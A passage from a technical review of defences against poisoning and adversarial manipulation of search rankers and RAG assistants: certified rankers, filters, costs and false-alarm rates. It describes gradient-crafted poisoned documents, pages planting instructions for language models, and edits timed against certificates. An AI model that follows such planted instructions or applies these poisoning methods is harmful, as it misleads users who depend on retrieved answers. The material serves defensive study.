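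An operator does not need to certify every search and could instead certify a sample of 200 queries overnight. With 1,000 copies and 100 candidates per query, this takes 20 million passes. The live system would still have to rank by averaged scores, because a certificate for the averaged ranker does not cover the ordinary one.

Filters need less computation, although some are still slow. Kumar and Sahaym timed them on one desktop processor without a graphics card, with ten candidates per query.

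| Filter | Seconds per query | Work possible before the search |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.50 | All of it |
| RAGuard | 0.49 | The predictability scores, but not the similarity to the question |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 0.13 | The document vectors, but not the clustering |
| RAGDefender | 0.02 | The document vectors, but not the grouping |
| Contradiction check | 7.26 | Very little |

Perplexity does not depend on the query, so a system can calculate it once, when it indexes a page. A contradiction check has to wait until the system has retrieved documents for the query, because it compares them with each other. Checking ten documents took 45 comparisons of about 0.16 seconds each. At that speed, 100 documents would take about 13 minutes, because they make 4,950 pairs. Graphics processors would reduce all these times, but the number of pairs would still grow with the square of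 the number of documents.

### What a system can compute in advance

A re-ranker such as BERT processes the query and the document together, so the system cannot calculate a score until it has the query. The system can store results for popular searches, but many searches are new.

A dense retriever turns documents into vectors separately from queries, and the system stores these vectors in advance. If the score is a dot product, averaging over altered copies could also happen in advance, because

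average of (q · v) = q · (average of v),

where q is the query's vector and v runs over the vectors of the document's copies. The system would store one averaged vector per document and search at its normal speed.

Processing 100 copies of each of the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages in advance would take 880 million model passes. A re-ranker that averages 100 copies of each of 100 candidates makes 10,000 passes per search, so it reaches the same total after 88,000 searches. For a busy search engine, processing the copies in advance would soon take fewer passes overall, and when a page changed, only that page would need new copies.

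The shortcut fails if the system converts each copy's score with an S-shaped function to fit it between 0 and 1, as re-rankers often do, because averaging the converted scores does not give the same result as converting the average score. It works with cosine similarity if every copy's vector has length 1 and the system does not rescale the average, but the penalty doubles because cosine scores run from −1 to 1. At 90% masking, a certificate against one changed word in a 58-word passage then requires a score gap of 0.21. When a retriever fetches the best 100 of several million documents, the scores at positions 100 and 101 will seldom differ by that much. Averaging in advance might still make attacks harder, but it would rarely provide a certificate for the candidate list.

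The system must also choose fresh random masks whenever a page changes. In a set of 50 copies at 90% masking, each word position is visible in about five copies on average, but a few positions will probably be visible in ten or more. An attacker who learned that the system reuses those masks could put the query's words in the most visible positions.

### The missing original

Wu and colleagues measure the certified robust query rate on clean ranked lists. The operators of a live system cannot tell whether someone has already altered the web text it receives. A certificate calculated from that text is still valid, but it covers only further changes.

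In the passport example, suppose the strong edit has already moved the courier advertisement, page E, into second place. The top three are then pages A (0.92), E (0.86) and B (0.81), followed by C (0.70) and D (0.52). If these scores are masked averages for 58-word pages and we ignore sampling error, changing one word at 90% masking can raise a score by at most 0.10. This is less than the 0.11 gap between B and C, so the list has a certificate against one changed word. The certificate is correct, but it protects the advertisement's place from page C, which the attack pushed out of the top three.

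The certificate also applies to honest edits. If page D corrected "six weeks" to "ten weeks", that one-word change could not move it into the top three, no matter how much more useful it made the page.

The same mathematics can answer a more useful question about a page already in the top K: would it still be there if someone changed R words back? If the received page differs from its original in at most R words, then

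original score ≥ received score − Δ,

where Δ is the masking penalty for R changed words. If the right-hand side is above the score at position K + 1, every possible original would also have been in the top K. The page may have changed, but it did not need those changes to get there. The comparison assumes that the page at position K + 1 is unaltered or that any alteration raised its score.

With one word changed back, page E would score at least 0.76 and stay above page C. With two words changed back, the penalty is 0.20, so the minimum score falls to 0.66 and the test cannot show whether page E would stay above page C. Page B, which was not manipulated, also fails the two-word test, so a failure is not evidence of manipulation.

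The reverse test can be stronger for inserted words. If a system deletes 90% of words at random before scoring and an attacker inserted r words, the bound for insertions gives

original score ≥ (received score − 1 + 0.9ʳ) / 0.9ʳ.

Suppose page E's averaged score under random deletion is also 0.86. If seven of its words were inserted by an attacker, the original page without them would score at least 0.71. If eight were inserted, it would score at least 0.67. The system could therefore rule out that a typical six-word trigger phrase alone had put page E in the top three.

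For synonym attacks, the reverse test needs a symmetric synonym table. Otherwise, the system might not be able to reach the original text from the one it received. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues run a reverse test.

None of this helps with a page that an attacker wrote from scratch, because it has no original version. If the system has an earlier copy of a page, that copy is more useful than a certified bound. The system can score both copies with its ordinary ranker, which takes two passes, and closely check pages whose scores rose sharply after a small edit. Honest authors also improve their pages, so a sharp rise justifies checking a page but not removing it.

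### Attacks on the first stage

Both ranking certificates cover only the candidates that the first stage has fetched, so they don't cover a page that an attack adds to the list. Such a page can also push out a good one. Suppose the first stage fetches five pages, with page C fifth, and the re-ranker places C in the top three. If an attacker's page takes fourth place in the first stage, C drops off the list. Even if the re-ranker puts the attacker's page last, page D moves up into the top three, although nobody edited D.

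Running an averaged re-ranker over the whole MS MARCO collection would take 440 million passes per search, even with 50 copies per passage. A longer candidate list makes it harder to push good pages out, but 1,000 candidates with 50 copies each take 50,000 passes. Using two retrievers, such as BM25 and a dense retriever, and reserving places in the list for each takes less compute. Poisoned passages that the dense retriever ranks highly then cannot displace the pages that BM25 found.

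Operators can save time by using an ordinary re-ranker to select 20 of the 100 candidates and averaging only those. With 50 to 200 copies of each page, this takes 1,000 to 4,000 further passes. However, the re-ranker then becomes another unprotected stage, and the certificate covers only the 20 pages it selected.

### False alarms when manipulation is rare

Researchers usually test filters on candidate lists that contain many poisoned documents. In Kumar and Sahaym's experiments, between 9% and 75% of candidates were poisoned. The share is probably far lower in most real searches.

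Suppose one retrieved page in 1,000 is manipulated, and RAGuard has the error rates measured on the original PoisonedRAG passages. Among a million retrieved pages, 1,000 are manipulated, and the filter catches 809 of them. It also discards 6.5% of the 999,000 honest pages, or about 64,900, so only 1.2% of the discarded pages are manipulated. The table gives the same calculation for other filters on the same test.

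| Filter | Honest pages discarded | Share of discards that are manipulated, if half of all pages are | The same share, if 1 page in 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 6.5% | 93% | 1.2% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 14.9% | 87% | 0.7% |
| RAGDefender | 2.5% | 97% | 3.7% |

If RAGuard's mistakes were independent, it would remove at least one honest result from about half of all searches that return ten. At this level of manipulation, half of the pages it discards would be manipulated only if it discarded no more than about one honest page in 1,200. Measuring a rate that low requires testing the filter on many thousands of honest pages.

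Kumar and Sahaym use a standard rule for deciding when to remove a page. If letting a manipulated page through does ρ times as much harm as removing an honest one, the system should remove a page when its probability of being manipulated is at least

1 / (1 + ρ).

With ρ = 20, the threshold for removing a page is 4.8%. A page that RAGuard flags in the example has only a 1.2% probability of being adversarial, so removing it makes sense only if missing an adversarial page does at least 80 times as much harm as removing a legitimate one. That might be true of a page that spreads malware, but it is unlikely to be true of an advertisement ranked second.

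A system can respond to a weak warning by lowering the page's rank, running a slower check or asking a person to review the page, rather than removing it. Human review is practical only for a small share of the 65,700 flagged pages in the example. Attackers can also exploit false alarms, and Kumar and Sahaym use a threat model that includes attackers who try to get honest documents blocked.

### Documented manipulation

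Wu and colleagues describe web search as a continuing competition in which many authors change their pages to rank higher. They cite earlier research on attacking rankers by replacing whole passages in a document. A certificate can quickly go out of date under these conditions, because it applies to one list of pages and any of them may change the next day.

*Explaining poisoned SERP* (Rijo, 2026) describes how malware, phishing and scam pages reach visible positions in search results through manipulated rankings, hacked sites or fraudulent advertisements. Defending the ranker does not stop the advertisements, because the ranker does not place them.

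AI answers are also a target. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but most of the researchers' attempts on other topics failed. One likely reason the invented concept succeeded is that no one else's pages about it competed with the researchers' posts. A majority vote among retrieved documents cannot help when every relevant document comes from the attacker.

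*Google ai search spam policy*, an online repost of a news report, describes how a BBC journalist got himself ranked in Google's AI results as the best "hot dog eating tech journalist". It also mentions biased "best-of" lists and "recommendation poisoning", which plants instructions for a language model to remember a website as an authority. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) reports research showing that manipulated public web pages can influence AI answers.

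False pages can mislead people even when there is no evidence of an attack on the ranking. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes how a real company's fictional website and unreliable answers from Google's search engine reinforced each other. The phone numbers listed online for a supposed multinational oil storage company belonged to a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office.

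These cases involve new pages, hacked sites or planted instructions, and researchers have not certified rankers against any of these. The cases do not show that synonym attacks are rare in practice, since a successful one would be hard to notice.

### What search companies say they do

Google's spam policies list many practices that have little to do with changing a few words, such as hiding text from visitors, showing search engines a different page, buying links, hacking sites, and buying expired domains for their reputation. The policies mention synonyms as a way to disguise copied pages. Such a copy is a new document, so a certificate for edits to existing pages would not cover it.

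Several of these practices exploit signals outside the page's text. Google says it generally assumes a new page matches the quality of the rest of its site. This gives attackers a reason to publish on a respected site or take one over. A certificate for the whole ranking would have to bound the effects of both these signals and the text score.

In May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to AI-generated answers in Search. The update introduced no new rules (PPC Land, 2026). Enforcement may be harder than the wording suggests. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites Cornell Tech research on why manipulation of these answers is difficult to stop at its source.

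Google says it detects violations of its rules with automated systems and, when needed, human review. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google also describes SpamBrain, an AI-based system that it updates from time to time to catch new types of spam. These are heuristic defences, and one would expect such updates when attackers keep adapting. Google does not mention a certified ranker in these descriptions, and no search company appears to have reported using one.

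### Retrievers built on language models

Most of the certified and adversarially trained rankers in the literature use BERT. Liu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that newer models are slower and more expensive to run. But Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* that retrievers built on large language models are increasingly replacing BERT-style ones. They tested six LLM-based retrievers and two older ones.

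Their main attack was corpus poisoning with full access to the retriever. They grouped training queries by similarity and used the retriever's gradients to write one 50-token document for each group. They then added 50 of these documents to collections of millions of documents and ran new queries. The table shows the percentage of queries with at least one planted document in the top 20.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
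|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (older) | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 (older) | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |

The newer retrievers were much harder to poison than Contriever, but some did no better than BGE-M3 on some collections. Contriever is particularly vulnerable because it scores documents by dot product, so an attacker can raise a document's score just by making its vector longer.

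GTE's zeros are impressive but do not certify its robustness, because another attack might succeed. Li and colleagues could not explain the result, partly because GTE's training details are not public. They tested two possible explanations by retraining a small Qwen3 model, once to spread its document vectors over more directions and once to let each word's representation draw on later words as well as earlier ones. Neither change consistently made the model more stable when they reworded queries.

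The planted documents also mixed fragments of several languages, so a perplexity filter would probably catch many of them. The experiment does not show how these retrievers handle fluent false pages, which attackers can write without using gradients and which are closer to the documented cases.

Documents written to fool one retriever fooled another less than 1% of the time, for every pair tested. This is reassuring for an operator who keeps the model secret, but the researchers did not test an attacker who first trains an imitation of the target, and they leave that as an open threat.

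Larger Qwen3 models were generally more robust. On HotpotQA, the attack's success rate fell from 25.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% for the one with 8 billion. But Tamber and Lin found that larger BGE models were less robust, so size is not a dependable defence.

Relying on larger models for robustness could also be expensive. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* estimates that improving both robustness and ranking quality by 10% over a retriever with 7 billion parameters would take a model with 175 billion parameters and ten times the training data. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates from models with at most 87 million parameters, about 2,000 times fewer than 175 billion.

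Ordinary changes to a query also remain a problem. On MS MARCO, replacing one query word with a synonym reduced a standard measure of ranking quality by 22% to 27% across the retrievers tested. This instability matters for certificates because each one covers only one exact wording of a query.

### Three kinds of system

The assumptions behind the defences hold to different degrees in an open web index, a company's closed document collection, and a RAG assistant that searches the web.

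| Assumption | Open web index | Company collection | RAG assistant using the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has an earlier, trusted version | Sometimes an earlier copy, but not a trusted one | Often, if the company keeps a version history | Rarely |
| The attacker changes only a few words | No | Only if the company restricts edits | No |
| Few retrieved documents are hostile | Likely for popular topics, doubtful for obscure ones | Likely if few accounts are compromised | Depends on the search engine and the topic |
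| There is time for extra model runs | Very little | More, because there are fewer searches | Some, because users already wait for an answer |

An open web index has to handle new pages and enormous numbers of searches, and very few of the pages it retrieves are manipulated. The defences that suit it best are fast checks at indexing time, signals from outside the text, and an adversarially trained ranker, which adds no time per search. Slower filters are better kept for suspicious pages or for subjects such as medicine and banking, where missing a manipulated page can do serious harm. Averaging scores over thousands of altered copies of a page could be used to audit selected queries, but it takes too much computation to run on every search and does not cover the attacks that search companies describe.

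Certificates are best suited to a company's collection, because the company can require every author to log in. Kumar and Sahaym assume such a system, in which each document has a verified source. If the retriever accepts at most one document per author, the number of hostile documents in a list cannot exceed the number of compromised accounts. With ten documents and at most two compromised accounts, a majority vote is safe if the leading answer is more than four votes ahead. Kumar and Sahaym also give each source a trust score, but in their tests the source always revealed whether a document was poisoned, so the results do not show how well such scores would work.

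Averaging is also more practical in a small collection. Encoding 100 masked copies of each of 25,000 documents takes 2.5 million passes, which a company could do in advance for a dense retriever. But the most damaging edit in a closed collection may not change the ranking. For example, an intruder could change "ten weeks" to "three weeks" on the official passport page, which already ranks first. A ranking certificate would still be valid, but readers would get the wrong answer. Requiring approval for edits and keeping a version history protect against this better than any defended ranker.

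For a RAG assistant, the guarantee needs to cover the answer or at least the documents used to write it. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG fit this purpose when several independent pages answer the question and most of them are honest. The assistant can run the language model on those pages in parallel, so the added delay may be tolerable even though computing costs several times more. On an obscure topic, all the relevant pages may come from one person, as with the invented concept. The assistant should then name its source and say that it found no independent confirmation.
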